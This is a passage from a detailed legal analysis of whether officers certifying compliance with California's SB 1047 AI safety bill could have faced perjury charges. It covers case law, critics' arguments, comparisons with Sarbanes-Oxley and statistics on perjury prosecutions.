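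A false statement must be material to count as perjury, which excludes trivial lies. Defense lawyer Barry Melton said in the ABA Journal's *California DA launches special unit to address plague of perjury*, "Braggadocio about the length of the fish you caught isn't perjury." In a trial, a false statement is material if it could probably have influenced the outcome. Cornell (2004), in *People v. Rubio*, rejected an older instruction under which a statement was material if it merely "could" have done so.

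The Judicial Council of California notes that this definition is wrong for required disclosure forms and that judges must supply a suitable one for other settings. A judge would have had to do this for an SB 1047 certification, and the jury would then have applied the definition, because the California Supreme Court held in *People v. Kobrin* that jurors decide materiality. Invented test results would almost certainly have been material, because the Frontier Model Division was to use the certifications to advise the Attorney General on possible violations, but a wrong telephone number for an outside consultant probably would not have been. It is no defense that the signer did not realize the information was material, or that the lie had no effect.

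**Knowledge and willfulness** matter most for predictions. The standard instruction requires jurors to acquit anyone who actually believed the statement, even if the belief was mistaken. According to the California Court of Appeal's *People v. Sparks* (2015), a mistake of fact must be "actual" but does not have to be reasonable. Jurors may still doubt that a defendant really held an unreasonable belief. If the signer later tried to correct the statement, they may treat that as evidence that the signer had not meant to lie.

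An officer could also make an honest mistake about the law. Certifying "compliance" with SB 1047 meant deciding what the bill required, and phrases such as "reasonable safeguards" were easy to misread. The California Supreme Court held in *People v. Hagen* (Werdegar, 1998) that people who misunderstand tax law in good faith do not "willfully" sign a false return. That decision interpreted a tax offense modeled on federal law, so it would not have settled an SB 1047 case. But perjury under section 118 requires knowing that the statement is false, and an officer who honestly misread the bill would have believed the certification was true.

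Prosecutors might have tried a second perjury provision, Section 129 of the California Penal Code. It applies when the law requires a person to make a report under oath and the person knows the report is false "in any particular". It looks stricter because it does not mention whether the false statement is material. It is arguable whether a certification under penalty of perjury counts as a report "under oath", but an honest mistake would not be a crime under this section either.

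### Punishment: jail or prison?

*Section 126* of the California Penal Code (2024) sets the sentence for perjury at two, three or four years. Until 2011, people served that sentence in state prison, as old copies of the code still show. Lawmakers then moved most people convicted of less serious felonies, including perjury, to county jails. *People v. Sheehy*, a 2014 decision, lists the main exceptions. People still go to state prison if they have a current or earlier conviction for a serious or violent felony, must register as sex offenders, or receive an extra penalty for aggravated white-collar crime.

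An officer with no record, convicted only of lying in a safety certification, would therefore normally have served the sentence in a county jail. Y Combinator's word "jail" was thus more accurate than "prison", the word Wiener used in his denial. The difference affects only where people serve their time, since perjury is a felony either way and a four-year sentence is no shorter in jail.

A judge can also grant probation. Agnew, whose case appears below, received 13 months of it, while Rubio asked for probation and got three years instead. A conviction can also lead to deportation for someone who is not a US citizen. In *Yim v. Barr*, a federal appeals court held that California perjury is an "aggravated felony" under immigration law when the term of imprisonment is at least a year (Ikuta, 2020). Two of the three men in that case had lied to the Department of Motor Vehicles, much like the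 driver's license applicants in Wiener's letter.

### Section 125 and careless signing

Section 125 of the California Penal Code puts an "unqualified statement" of something the speaker does not know to be true on the same footing as a deliberate falsehood.

Read literally, the section would make a chief technology officer guilty of perjury for honestly certifying compliance and turning out to be wrong. No officer can know for certain that a large company has met every one of its duties or that its safeguards will hold.

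A San Francisco trial judge read it that way in the 1890s. Carl Von Tiedeman, on trial over a forged deed, said that a woman calling herself Harriet Christy had deceived him. His lawyer showed him a photograph and asked whether it showed the same woman, and he answered, "Certainly." Prosecutors said it did not and charged him with perjury. The judge told the jury that a witness may safely say he believes something, but that a witness who states it positively and is wrong has claimed knowledge he could not have had. The jury convicted Von Tiedeman.

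The California Supreme Court reversed the conviction in *People v. Von Tiedeman* (1898). Justice Garoutte objected that the trial judge's reading removed criminal intent from the crime. Under that reading, a witness who saw John Smith on Sunday but honestly swore it was Saturday would be a perjurer.

Garoutte read section 125 together with section 118, which requires the statement to be willful. The speaker must make it "with the consciousness that he did not know that it was true", and must intend others to take it as fact. Section 125 therefore covers witnesses who know they know nothing about the matter, but not people who carelessly form an honest belief, even if "a little diligence" would have shown them their mistake.

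Some later decisions sound harsher. Moore (1947), in *People v. Agnew*, wrote that "a reckless statement which is not known to be true" is perjury if it proves false. Agnew had sworn in a lawsuit that a local judge and another man were running houses of prostitution in Oxnard. In *People v. Bass*, the defendant had testified that a doctor gave him a prescription for narcotics. Fourt (1959) wrote that Bass had at the very least spoken "rashly and recklessly", and that this "might well constitute perjury".

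There was strong evidence of dishonesty in both cases, although these passages alone might suggest that a careless signature is enough. Agnew admitted that he "felt awfully riled up" at the judge who had tried him for drunk driving, and Moore thought the jury could infer that Agnew did not sincerely believe his accusations. Bass claimed he had relied on what was written on the prescription form, but the trial court did not believe him. Both decisions also came from the Court of Appeal, which has to follow the California Supreme Court, where Werdegar repeated Garoutte's test in 1998.

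Carelessness therefore becomes criminal when signers know that they don't know whether their statement is true. An officer who assumes all is well because the safety team has always been reliable still holds a belief, even if its basis is weak. Section 125 applies if an officer knows they have no idea whether the company tested the model but certifies without qualification that it did.

Many people would fall between these two officers. Someone might half believe the safety team and half suspect that it had cut corners, and the decisions do not establish how much doubt is too much. The standard jury instruction does not help much. Jurors always hear that an actual belief is a defense. If the evidence supports it and a party asks, they also hear section 125 in nearly its original words, but without Garoutte's explanation that the speaker must be conscious of not knowing, so they would have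 to reconcile the two rules themselves.

The word "unqualified" gives a cautious signer some protection. An officer could write that they believed the company had complied, based on named test reports and assurances from named staff. The July text encouraged this by asking for an account of the officer's own checks. But careful wording doesn't protect someone who lies about what they believe. Agnew argued that he had sworn only "on information and belief", but the court answered that swearing to a belief you know to be baseless is as bad as swearing to the fact.

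### Five invented cases

All five cases assume that the 3 July text had become law.

#### An honest forecast, followed by a catastrophe

An officer certifies that, according to the company's assessment, its new model is unlikely to help anyone attack critical infrastructure. The officer believes this. Eight months later, attackers use the model to shut down a power grid, causing $900 million in damage.

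This is not perjury, because the officer did not know of anything false in the certification. The attack might show that the assessment was wrong, although an event correctly judged unlikely can still happen. It could not show that the officer disbelieved the assessment eight months earlier. Sloppy testing would not make this perjury either, although the company might then lose a civil suit.

The officer would have faced more legal risk by writing that the model could not possibly help with such an attack. Nobody could know that, and if the officer realized this, a prosecutor could have invoked section 125. The bill did not require such a statement.

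#### An officer who hides test results

Testers report that a model gave workable instructions for making a nerve agent. The officer leaves their report out and certifies that the tests found no serious chemical risk.

This is very likely perjury. The deciding element is again knowledge, and the officer has read the report and knows that the certification is false. Materiality would be easy to prove, because the state wanted to know about exactly this kind of dangerous result. The testers' evidence and written report could together satisfy the corroboration rule.

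Omitting the chemical weapons result from the certification would be only slightly safer for the officer. The certification had to include the outcome of the company's assessment, and the officer was also swearing to compliance with the whole section, so knowingly leaving out a required result would make the claim of compliance false. In *Hagen*, the court upheld the convictions of a defendant whose tax returns similarly left out money his wife had embezzled.

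#### An officer who certifies compliance without checking

Suppose an officer about to board a flight signs the annual certification without reading it, but the company never built the shutdown capability that the bill required.

Whether signing was perjury depends on what the officer knew and believed. If the head of safety had said the week before that everything was in place, and the officer believed it, there is no perjury, though relying on one conversation may be careless. If the officer knew they had no idea whether the company could shut the model down and signed anyway, section 125, which extends the knowledge requirement, would probably make it perjury.

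The officer's description of how they had verified compliance would complicate the case. An officer who knowingly signed a description of a review that never took place would have lied, and the prosecutor would not need section 125. An officer who admitted to having checked nothing would have a much better defense, because the admission qualifies the claim of compliance. But it would also give the Attorney General a reason to investigate the company.

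The second question is what would happen if the officer swore that the company had complied without knowing whether it had, and the statement turned out to be true. Garoutte thought that a witness who swears to something while aware of not knowing whether it is true is guilty even if it turns out to be true. Werdegar wrote a century later that perjury requires proof that the statement was false. The later view makes a conviction unlikely, and few prosecutors would want to try such a case anyway.

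#### An officer who states an opinion not actually held

An officer might write to a colleague that the safety protocol would "fail the first time anyone seriously tests it", then certify the same morning that the risk of it failing is low.

California courts have held that an opinion can be false. In *People v. Dixon* (1950), an ambulance driver had testified after a collision that he "would estimate" his speed at between 20 and 30 miles an hour. He later swore in an affidavit that he had been driving faster than 50. He argued that nobody could directly contradict an estimate. The court replied that any witness could then lie safely by adding "in my opinion", and upheld two convictions for perjury.

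The officer's statement is therefore probably perjury. It is false because the officer doesn't hold the opinion they claim to hold, and it meets the deciding element, knowledge, because the officer knows what they really think.

Proving it would be harder than in *Dixon*. There, the driver of the other car could testify that the ambulance had been going about 50 miles an hour, so the estimate could be checked against a fact. Nobody can measure the true risk that a safety protocol will fail. Dooling approved a conviction that combined testimony contradicting the underlying facts with evidence that the defendant did not hold the opinion. In the officer's case, a prosecutor would want both the message and something like tests in which the protocol had already failed. If the tests were ambiguous and the message was the only other evidence, the defense could say that the officer had been exaggerating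 in a bad mood or had changed their mind by the afternoon.

#### An engineer who signs nothing

An engineer designs a filter to stop a model from helping with cyberattacks. The filter has a flaw that the engineer should have noticed, and criminals exploit the flaw to cause enormous damage.

The engineer has not committed perjury, because they never made a statement under penalty of perjury. Even deliberately building a bad filter would not be perjury. Most people who would call themselves AI developers are in the same position.

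An engineer could still face a charge of *subornation*, which means willfully getting another person to commit perjury and carries the same punishment. That might happen if the engineer persuaded the signing officer to certify results they both knew were invented. If the engineer tricked an honest officer with fake results, the officer would not commit perjury, because the officer would believe the certification. The engineer would then probably not be guilty of subornation, though laws against fraud might apply.

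### Applying the law to the claims

The misuse claim does not describe perjury, because failing to foresee misuse is not a statement and so does not meet the first element. Section 125 brings the law closest to the claim. Suppose an officer certified that the company had assessed how people might misuse its model, knowing that they had no idea whether anyone had done the assessment. If nobody had done it, the certification would probably be perjury. The crime would be complete as soon as the officer sent the certification to the state, even if nobody ever misused the model. A later disaster might lead prosecutors to look at the certification, but it would not be part of the offense.

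The misstatement claim is much closer to the law. It describes perjury accurately if the misstatement was material and the officer knew it was false.

Wiener and Brookings erred slightly in the other direction, because neither mentioned section 125. An officer who signed a certification without knowing whether it was true might not consider that lying, and might be reassured to hear that only intentional liars were at risk. But California law treats that officer as a liar too if the certification was false and the officer knew they didn't know whether it was true.

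## Could an honest developer still have had reason to fear prosecution?

An officer who certified honestly under SB 1047 had little reason to fear a conviction, but could reasonably have worried about being investigated and about what it would take to sign safely. The bill's more careful critics argued that the certification covered matters so uncertain that an honest answer might later look like a lie. This argument did not depend on claiming that misuse was a crime.

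### Were the risks too vague to swear to?

The fullest version of this argument is in the letter that a16z's lawyers sent Wiener on 2 August. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) conceded that he was "generally correct that perjury requires purposeful conduct", which is hard to square with the misuse claim. The rest of the argument went roughly like this:

1. California's standard for perjury is willfulness, which is not quite the same as intent.
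2. Officers would have to swear to things that nobody can state precisely, such as the risk that a safety protocol would fail and the "magnitude" of the harms a model might cause.
3. They would therefore have to decide which risks to mention and how to describe them.
4. An officer who left out "some dire consequence, regardless of likelihood" could face criminal liability.
5. Fear of this would discourage AI development in California.

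The point about willfulness is correct but doesn't help the firm much. Citing general jury instructions, its lawyers defined the word as a willingness to do the act and knowledge of the relevant facts. That is enough for many California crimes, even if the person did not mean to break the law. But the instruction for perjury, which they did not cite, also requires the signer to know the statement is false and to intend to certify falsely. An officer who willingly signs a statement they believe is true does not meet that test.

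Developers would indeed have had to answer imprecise questions. Suppose an officer estimates that attackers could use a model to cause up to $2 billion in damage, and an attack later causes $30 billion. To prove perjury, a prosecutor would have to show that the officer did not believe the estimate. Vague questions usually make that harder, because they leave room for many honest answers. The officer could also have given a range, or written that nobody could estimate the figure reliably.

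The firm's lawyers also got the timing wrong. They wrote that developers would have to certify risks "even before those products are made commercially available". That was true of the limited duty exemption, which the Assembly had removed in June. Under the July text, which the letter quoted, the first sworn filing was due 30 days after release. By then the officer would have had test results from a finished model, instead of having to guess about one the company had yet to train.

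### Leaving out a remote danger

The bill required developers to report only the critical harms that a model "may reasonably cause or enable", not every conceivable danger. Andreessen Horowitz quoted those words, then wrote as if an officer had to report dire consequences however unlikely. The bill also defined critical harm to cover only a few kinds of catastrophe, which narrowed the task further.

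An officer who failed to mention that a model could help someone poison a city's water supply would not necessarily have lied. One officer might never have thought of it, and so not have known that anything was missing. Another might have considered it and honestly concluded that it was far-fetched, in which case the bill did not require mentioning it. A third, who thought it quite likely and left it out because it would look bad, would have lied.

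The dishonest officer might argue that every sentence in the filing was true. The best-known American decision on this defense is *Bronston v. United States*, from 1973. Samuel Bronston, a film producer, was testifying at a bankruptcy hearing when a lawyer asked whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He answered truthfully that his company had had one for about six months, but did not mention that he had also had a personal account. The US Supreme Court overturned his perjury conviction. It held that a literally true answer is not perjury under federal law, even if the witness means it to mislead, and reasoned that the lawyer should have asked a follow-up question.

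*Bronston* interpreted a federal statute, so it does not settle what section 118 of California's Penal Code means. But section 118 also requires a false statement, and an omission by itself is not a statement. This gives an honest officer some extra protection, because a prosecutor could not prove perjury merely by showing that the certification left out a danger.

The rule would have protected a dishonest officer much less, because knowingly leaving out a required harm would have made the sworn claim of compliance literally false. The reasoning in *Bronston* also applies less well to a written filing, because nobody is there to ask a follow-up question.

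An officer who dismissed a danger in good faith can look a lot like one who hid it, because both knew about the danger and didn't report it. A prosecutor would look for emails showing what the officer really thought, and a tester's email warning of disaster might look damning even if the officer had good reasons for disagreeing. The simplest protection would have been to mention the danger and explain why it seemed remote.

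Andreessen Horowitz predicted that lawyers would recommend this for every risk they could think of, until the state could learn very little from the filings. The firm cited a study in the accounting journal *Abacus* that found that, beyond a certain point, more financial disclosure was associated with worse decisions by analysts. This is a good objection to the certification as a source of information, but it isn't evidence that an honest officer would go to jail, since it depends on officers being able to protect themselves by writing more. The problem might also have been smaller here than in finance, because the state would have received only a few filings a year, each with a description of the tests behind it.

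### How many companies would have had to sign?

The letter presented all this as a threat to startups. It correctly said that the bill had no exception for them, since coverage depended on the model, not the company's age or size. But the firm exaggerated how many startups would have had a covered model.

It wrote that training costs at early-stage AI startups "routinely exceed" $100 million. As evidence, it cited the many startups that had raised more than that from investors, but the bill counted only the cost of the computing power used to train a single model. It also said that at least three existing models were above the bill's threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, but that threshold applied to fine-tuning a model that was already covered. A model trained from scratch had to exceed 10^26 operations to be covered, and Wiener's office told the Assembly Judiciary Committee that all existing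 models were believed to fall short of that.

The firm's broadest claim was that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. But under the July text, only a "developer" had to certify anything, and that meant someone who trained a covered model or fine-tuned one with enough computing power. A startup that made small changes to an open model did not have to certify anything.

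A better argument was that the bill could later have required small companies to file sworn certifications. From 2027, the Frontier Model Division could have changed the amount of fine-tuning that made a company a developer. The July text set no minimum cost for fine-tuned models, so the division could have set the threshold low enough to include them. Ng and a16z both raised this possibility, and it was a fair criticism of the text they were reading.

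### Experts who disagree and juries with hindsight

Ng's main objection was that the bill required knowledge that did not exist. In his column, *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, he pointed out that even leading researchers aren't sure what harms models might cause. They also disagree about how best to protect models from misuse and which protections would be "appropriate" to the risk. He asked how a team of developers was supposed to work this out and then swear to the answer.

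Disagreement among experts about a model's safety would usually have helped an officer accused of perjury, because a prosecutor would have struggled to prove that the officer knew the optimistic view was false. The officer could also have described the disagreement in the certification.

Ng's objection is stronger for an officer who honestly has no opinion. The company could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, and the officer had to certify that the company had obeyed this rule. An officer who could not tell whether the risk was unreasonable could hardly swear that it was not, and section 125 made it dangerous to do so anyway. The honest choices were to qualify the certification, which might prompt an investigation of the company, or to refuse to sign, which would put the company in breach of the bill unless another senior officer signed. Either choice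 would have kept the officer out of jail but could have been expensive for the company.

Ng also worried about hindsight. He imagined a developer who releases a model with safeguards they "genuinely felt were reasonable". A few years later, when opinions about AI have changed, an aggressive prosecutor persuades a jury that the safeguards were not reasonable.

This example confuses a civil suit with a perjury trial. The officer's sincerity would be a defense to perjury, even if every expert now disagreed with the officer, but it would not be enough to protect the company in a civil suit over its safeguards.

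Still, jurors would have to decide whether to believe the officer, possibly after thousands of people had died. The worse the safeguards looked by then, the harder it would be for jurors to believe that the officer had thought them adequate. The high standard of proof makes a wrongful conviction less likely but cannot rule one out.

Ng, who stressed that he was not a lawyer, suggested expert advice as a partial remedy. This is sensible, because a qualified adviser's written opinion is good evidence of what the officer believed when signing. The certification would already have contained much of this evidence, in the officer's account of their own checks. But the advice would help only if the officer gave the adviser the full facts and believed the advice. If the officer certified the opposite of what the adviser had said, the opinion would have helped the prosecutor.

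Chris Lengerich, founder of the startup Context Fund, made a similar argument about time in Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* (2024). He accepted that perjury makes sense for statements about the past, but doubted that a developer could prove their view of a future risk would match that of "an unknown judge and jury in 10 years", especially with no earlier cases to go by.

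A developer would not have had to prove this, because a jury can disagree with a forecast without thinking that the forecaster lied. Lengerich spoke in early June, before the Assembly removed the exemption, so his complaint was more accurate then than it would have been a month later. He was also right that there were no close precedents, since an ambulance driver's estimate of his own speed is very different from a chief technology officer's estimate of the risk of a biological attack.

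Wiener's side did not answer this concern very well. Ari Kagan, an AI consultant working with Wiener, told a town hall in May that enforcement would be "extremely light-touch" because the Attorney General had limited capacity and would pursue only extraordinarily important cases. That may have been true of the civil penalties. But county district attorneys usually prosecute perjury, and they would not have needed the Attorney General to act first. Kagan was also predicting how officials would behave, which is less reassuring than a limit in the law. Even by his standard, a catastrophe involving a covered model would have been important enough to pursue.

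### Would the new agency have written the jury instructions?

Ball offered a different reason to distrust Wiener's assurances. After the Senate passed the bill in May, he wrote in Hyperdimensional that the Frontier Model Division could write the jury instructions for perjury cases against developers. He quoted a list of factors the Division had to consider, including how rigorous a developer's protocol was and how it compared with those of similar developers. If those factors decided who had committed perjury, a developer with a mediocre protocol might be convicted without having lied.

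Jury instructions can change what a prosecutor has to prove in practice, so the argument is serious, but Ball misread what these instructions were for. The California Legislature's July text describes them as being for "actions involving violations of Section 22603", the section containing the developer's safety duties. The Attorney General would have enforced that section through civil suits, whereas perjury is a crime under the Penal Code. According to the Assembly Judiciary Committee's analysis, which CalMatters reproduces, the instructions were "to be used in civil actions to enforce the bill's provisions".

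The factors also suggest a civil case. How a company's protocol compares with others helps a jury decide whether the company was careful enough, but is little help in deciding whether an officer lied. California already had a standard jury instruction on perjury, which the bill did not change.

Any instructions the Division wrote for the courts would have been only proposals, which the Judicial Council was free to reject. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee's analysis, the Council expected to follow its usual procedure, with advisory committee review and public comment before any vote.

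A narrower version of Ball's argument is harder to dismiss. If an officer had sworn that the company complied with section 22603, jurors in a perjury trial would have needed to know what compliance meant to decide whether the statement was false. A judge might well have used the Division's explanation of the safety duties to instruct them. But the jurors would also have had to decide whether the officer knew that the company had not complied, which the Division's list did not address.

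### What did the Senate committee say about jail costs?

Ball also cited the phrase "increased incarceration costs" from the Senate Appropriations Committee. He called incarceration one of the bill's leading costs and wrote that California was preparing for the expense of "criminalizing AI development".

The phrase is genuine. It comes from the estimate that Chau also quoted, of "hundreds of thousands of dollars" a year for counties. The committee's staff, who analyzed the 30 April text for a hearing on 16 May, illustrated the possible costs with some simple arithmetic, which can be compared with their figures for the Department of Technology, where the new Division would have been based:

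| Cost | Basis for the figure | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| County jail | One person a year sentenced to three years, at $29,000 for each year in jail | $87,000 |
| Perjury trials | Four trials a year, each taking two days, at $8,300 a day | $66,400 a year |
| Department of Technology, startup | Recruiting staff and hiring consultants | More than $7 million |
| Department of Technology, ongoing | 24 positions and outside consultants | More than $9 million a year |

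The jail figure in the table is about 1 percent of the department's ongoing yearly cost, so incarceration was not a leading cost of the bill. Ball may have meant that it was one of the four items on the committee's list.

The staff did not explain how they got from $87,000 to "hundreds of thousands". At their price, even $200,000 a year would require more than two people to receive three-year sentences every year, which would have been a lot of convictions under a law that covered only a handful of companies. The staff did not estimate how many officers would have to sign certifications or how many of those were likely to lie. They introduced both perjury examples with "if", and neither reads as a forecast.

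Unlike the Senate estimate, the Assembly Appropriations Committee's analysis did not include incarceration costs. The committee considered the 3 July text on 7 August, and its analysis listed costs for the new Division, the courts and the Department of Justice. The text still required certifications under penalty of perjury, so the omission does not mean that the criminal exposure had gone. But it suggests that the Senate estimate was weak evidence of how many people would be jailed.

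### Investigation, legal advice and caution

For an honest officer, an investigation was a more realistic worry than a conviction. Prosecutors can investigate and even charge someone on much less evidence than they need to convict. Even a person who is later acquitted can spend months under suspicion and a lot of money on lawyers before trial.

The bill would have given investigators a large written record. Under the July text, a developer had to let employees report suspected violations anonymously within the company, and had to keep the reports and its responses for at least seven years. At least once a quarter, it also had to share them with officers and directors who were not implicated in the reports. A chief technology officer would have regularly received written warnings from worried staff. Some would have been mistaken, but after a disaster a prosecutor could have used any of them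 to argue that the officer knew something was wrong.

The same records could have protected an honest officer. If the company had looked into a warning and rejected it, a written explanation from that time would have been much better evidence of good faith than one offered after the disaster. An officer who ignored the warnings would have had no such record.

The penalty of perjury also put the officer who signed at personal risk. A company can pay a civil penalty, but a chief technology officer convicted of perjury could go to jail. An officer facing that risk might reasonably have wanted more tests, more outside opinions and a personal lawyer before signing, even if the company thought the model was ready. Andreessen Horowitz argued that such costs would favor large companies, which already employ many lawyers, over startups that spend most of their money on computing power. That is plausible,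 although a company able to spend more than $100 million on computing power for one model could probably have afforded good legal advice.

The threat of perjury was meant to cause some of this caution, such as an officer delaying a certification to find out whether the shutdown system worked. But it would have done harm if officers had sent the state too many trivial warnings, or if companies had withheld useful models because nobody would sign. Ng thought that some developers would not release their most advanced products, and Andreessen Horowitz wrote that the bill would "undoubtedly" have a chilling effect. Neither offered evidence of how large the effect would be.

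This effect is also hard to separate from that of the civil penalties. Most of the words that alarmed Ng, such as "reasonable" and "appropriate", came from the safety duties, and the Attorney General could have sued over those duties whether or not anyone had signed under penalty of perjury. An honest but careless developer could have lost such a suit and paid millions of dollars, so for most honest developers the civil penalties were the greater danger.

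## How often are false sworn statements prosecuted?

California prosecutors seldom charge anyone with lying in a sworn statement, although the state's main crime reports have no figure for this. Some of SB 1047's defenders cited the rarity of charges in response to warnings about jail, but it is only a partial answer, because most of what lawyers say about how rare perjury cases are concerns witnesses in court. An SB 1047 certification would have been a written document, and prosecutors do bring perjury charges over paperwork, sometimes when only a few hundred dollars are involved.

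### Everyday sworn paperwork

Most adults in California have probably signed something under penalty of perjury. Wiener gave tax returns and driver's license applications as examples. In *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander wrote that half of what he does in an average day as a doctor is done under penalty of perjury, and gave medical leave forms as an example.

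Some people feared that a developer could go to jail for making a mistake about an AI. Alexander replied that perjury requires a deliberate lie, which is hard to prove, so prosecutors rarely charge it. He said the penalty of perjury is just the government's way of saying "it's on the honor system", and that he does not go to jail if he writes a wrong diagnosis on a leave form.

The comparison with doctors works well for honest mistakes. Doctors sign their forms even though a diagnosis, much like an assessment of what a model might do, is a professional judgment from incomplete evidence. But "honor system" understates the penalty. A doctor who knowingly swore that a healthy patient was ill could face a felony charge, even if few prosecutors would bring one.

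A doctor who fills out a leave form also describes just one patient, usually one the doctor has examined. An officer signing an SB 1047 certification would have vouched that other people had carried out dozens of duties. An executive who signs on behalf of a company is a better comparison.

### What executives already sign

Andreessen Horowitz's lawyers wrote in their August letter to Wiener that software developers had never faced a duty like the one in SB 1047. This may be right in a narrow sense, since it is hard to find another law that required makers of general-purpose software to swear to a state agency that they had met its safety rules. But executives in many industries, including software, already signed statements about their companies and could go to prison for lying in them.

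The best-known example is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. It requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of every public company, including software companies, to sign two certifications with each quarterly and annual report. In the first, they state that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood, and that they have evaluated the company's internal controls. In the second, they certify that the report complies with securities law and fairly presents the company's finances. An officer who signs the second certification knowing that the report doesn't meet those requirements faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine, or up to 20 years and $5 million if the false certification is willful.

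A closer example is a form that the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency introduced in 2024, while the Legislature was debating SB 1047. Companies selling software to the government had to attest on the form that they followed certain secure development practices. The form included a warning that willfully false information could violate the federal law against false statements. The difference between that crime and perjury would matter little to an executive deciding whether to sign.

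| Statement | Who signs | Subject | Maximum term for a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 annual certification, July text | Chief technology officer or someone more senior | Compliance with the bill's safety duties | 4 years |
| Sarbanes-Oxley criminal certification | Chief executive and finance chief | The company's financial reports | 10 years, or 20 if willful |
| Federal software security form, 2024 | Chief executive or an authorized employee | How the company develops its software | 5 years |

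Andreessen Horowitz could fairly reply that accounting has detailed rules and a long-established auditing profession, while AI safety has neither, so a finance chief certifying accounts knows much better than an AI developer what the words mean. That is a reason to worry about the content of SB 1047's certification, but personal, criminally enforceable certifications already existed.

Thousands of companies file Sarbanes-Oxley certifications several times a year, yet prosecutors have rarely charged anyone with signing a false one. The most famous cases came from a fraud at HealthSouth, an Alabama hospital company. Two of its former finance chiefs, Weston Smith and William Owens, pleaded guilty to charges that included false certification, and both received prison sentences. Richard Scrushy, the chief executive, was the first to stand trial under the certification rule. He said his subordinates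 had hidden the fraud from him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005, although all five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty.

Scrushy's acquittal suggests how hard it can be to prove what an executive at the top of a large company knew. Prosecutions for false certification are probably also rare because an executive who signs false accounts has usually committed fraud as well, and prosecutors can charge that instead. Under SB 1047, prosecutors would often have had fewer alternatives, because breaking the bill's safety duties was not itself a crime. If an officer had hidden dangerous test results from the state, perjury might have been the most obvious charge.

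### California's missing numbers

Police in California made 274,566 felony arrests in 2025, according to the California Department of Justice's *Crime in California 2025*, but the report has no separate count for perjury. An appendix lists the Penal Code sections in each arrest category. Section 118, the main perjury section, is not in any named category, so arrests under it must be counted in "All Other Felony Offenses". Section 128, which covers perjury that causes the execution of an innocent person, is listed under homicide.

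Even if the department had listed perjury separately, it would have missed some perjury arrests, because when police arrest someone for several offenses on the same day, it counts only the one with the most severe possible punishment.

Prison records do not show how many people were imprisoned for perjury. The last useful ones date from before 2011, when people convicted of perjury still normally went to state prison. In 2007, 67,795 people entered prison with new felony sentences, including 20,808 who had been on parole, according to the California Department of Corrections and Rehabilitation's *Characteristics of Felon New Admissions and Parole Violators Returned* (2008). The department did not list perjury separately. It presumably counted perjurers among the 2,579 people (3.8 percent) whose crimes it called "other offenses", where they could have numbered a handful or several hundred.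 The department listed escape separately even though it accounted for only 48 people, so the lack of a separate figure for perjury does not show that the number was tiny.

The Legislature had no better figures, which is why the Senate committee's estimate of jail and court costs relied on hypothetical defendants.

National statistics are not much better. The Los Angeles Times' *Time-Honored Oath to ‘Whole Truth’ May Be Losing Aura* (1998) reported, without giving a source, that perjury made up less than 1 percent of criminal cases nationwide. The figure is old, and "less than 1 percent" could still be a lot of people, since 1 percent of California's felony arrests in 2025 would be more than 2,700. Zócalo Public Square, introducing a book on the subject by the journalist James Stewart, said that nobody keeps statistics on perjury and false statements.

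The belief that perjury cases are rare therefore rests mostly on what prosecutors and defense lawyers say, though they agree with one another. A spokeswoman for the Los Angeles County district attorney said in 1998 that the office rarely prosecuted people for lying in court proceedings. In 2016, the district attorney of Lake County called perjury prosecutions "extremely rare any place in the state". Prosecutors are well placed to know, since they decide which cases to bring, but they were talking mainly about lying in court.

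### Lake County's perjury unit

Lake County, a rural area north of San Francisco, shows what happens when a prosecutor goes looking for perjury. In 1998 a jury there convicted Luther Jones of molesting a girl. In 2016, after he had spent 18 years in prison, she said her mother, who was in a custody dispute with Jones, had told her to lie. The district attorney, Don Anderson, helped free Jones and set up a Perjury Investigation Unit in June 2016. The unit may have been the first in any American district attorney's office, according to the Associated Press' *Lying under oath draws California prosecutor's ire*. Until then, Anderson had heard of only one local perjury prosecution, about 30 years earlier, he said in Lake County News' *District Attorney’s Office Perjury Investigation Unit files first case*.

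Anderson gave the unit one of his 14 deputies, Daniel Flesch, and a full-time investigator. He predicted that cases would overwhelm them. By late November they had received about 40 referrals, mostly from other lawyers, but the ABA Journal reports that they had brought only three cases. Some of the other referrals may still have been under investigation. The unit never charged the mother in the Jones case, because the three-year limit for prosecuting someone for persuading another person to commit perjury had passed.

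The first case was unusually easy to prove. A woman accused of violating her probation gave the court copies of monthly reports and testified that she had mailed them early in the year, but they were on a version of the form that did not exist then. Anderson said she admitted what she had done when his staff met her outside the courtroom. She later pleaded guilty to one count of perjury.

Before she lied, she faced a recommended 30 days in county jail. In February 2017 a judge sentenced her to four years and eight months, according to Lake County News' *District Attorney’s Office reports on first sentencing for perjury unit* (2017). One count of perjury carries at most four years, so part of that sentence was presumably for something else.

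The other two cases were harder. In a custody dispute, a mother and her boyfriend denied in court that they drank and fought. The father's lawyer presented evidence from a sheriff's deputy who had twice gone to the mother's home and found that she was drunk and had been fighting with the boyfriend. The mother said she had not understood the legal definition of "domestic violence" when she testified. Bennett Gershman, a law professor at Pace Law School, told the ABA Journal that such testimony might be too vague to support a perjury conviction.

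Her explanation might have been false, but a prosecutor would have had to disprove it. An AI company's officer could have given a similar explanation about "reasonable safeguards" or "unreasonable risk".

Lawyers who spoke about the unit gave other reasons why intent is hard to prove. Witnesses can forget things, remember the same event differently, or get confused by a lawyer's questions. Others believe things that are plainly untrue. Geoffrey Hazard, a retired law professor in San Francisco, told the Associated Press, "If the person was just deluded, that's not intent." He added that district attorneys may not have the resources for complicated perjury cases. An SB 1047 case would have been complicated, and the prosecutor would have needed experts to explain the company's tests.

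Anderson's unit continued to make arrests. *Lucerne man arrested for perjury in April 2016 shooting case* (Larson 2017) describes a three-month investigation of a man who said someone had shot him. The unit concluded that he had accidentally shot himself in the leg, and it exonerated the man he had accused. According to Lake County News' *Hidden Valley Lake man arrested for perjury*, the unit arrested a father in 2018 over both his testimony and a written affidavit in a custody dispute.

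### Lies in court and lies on forms

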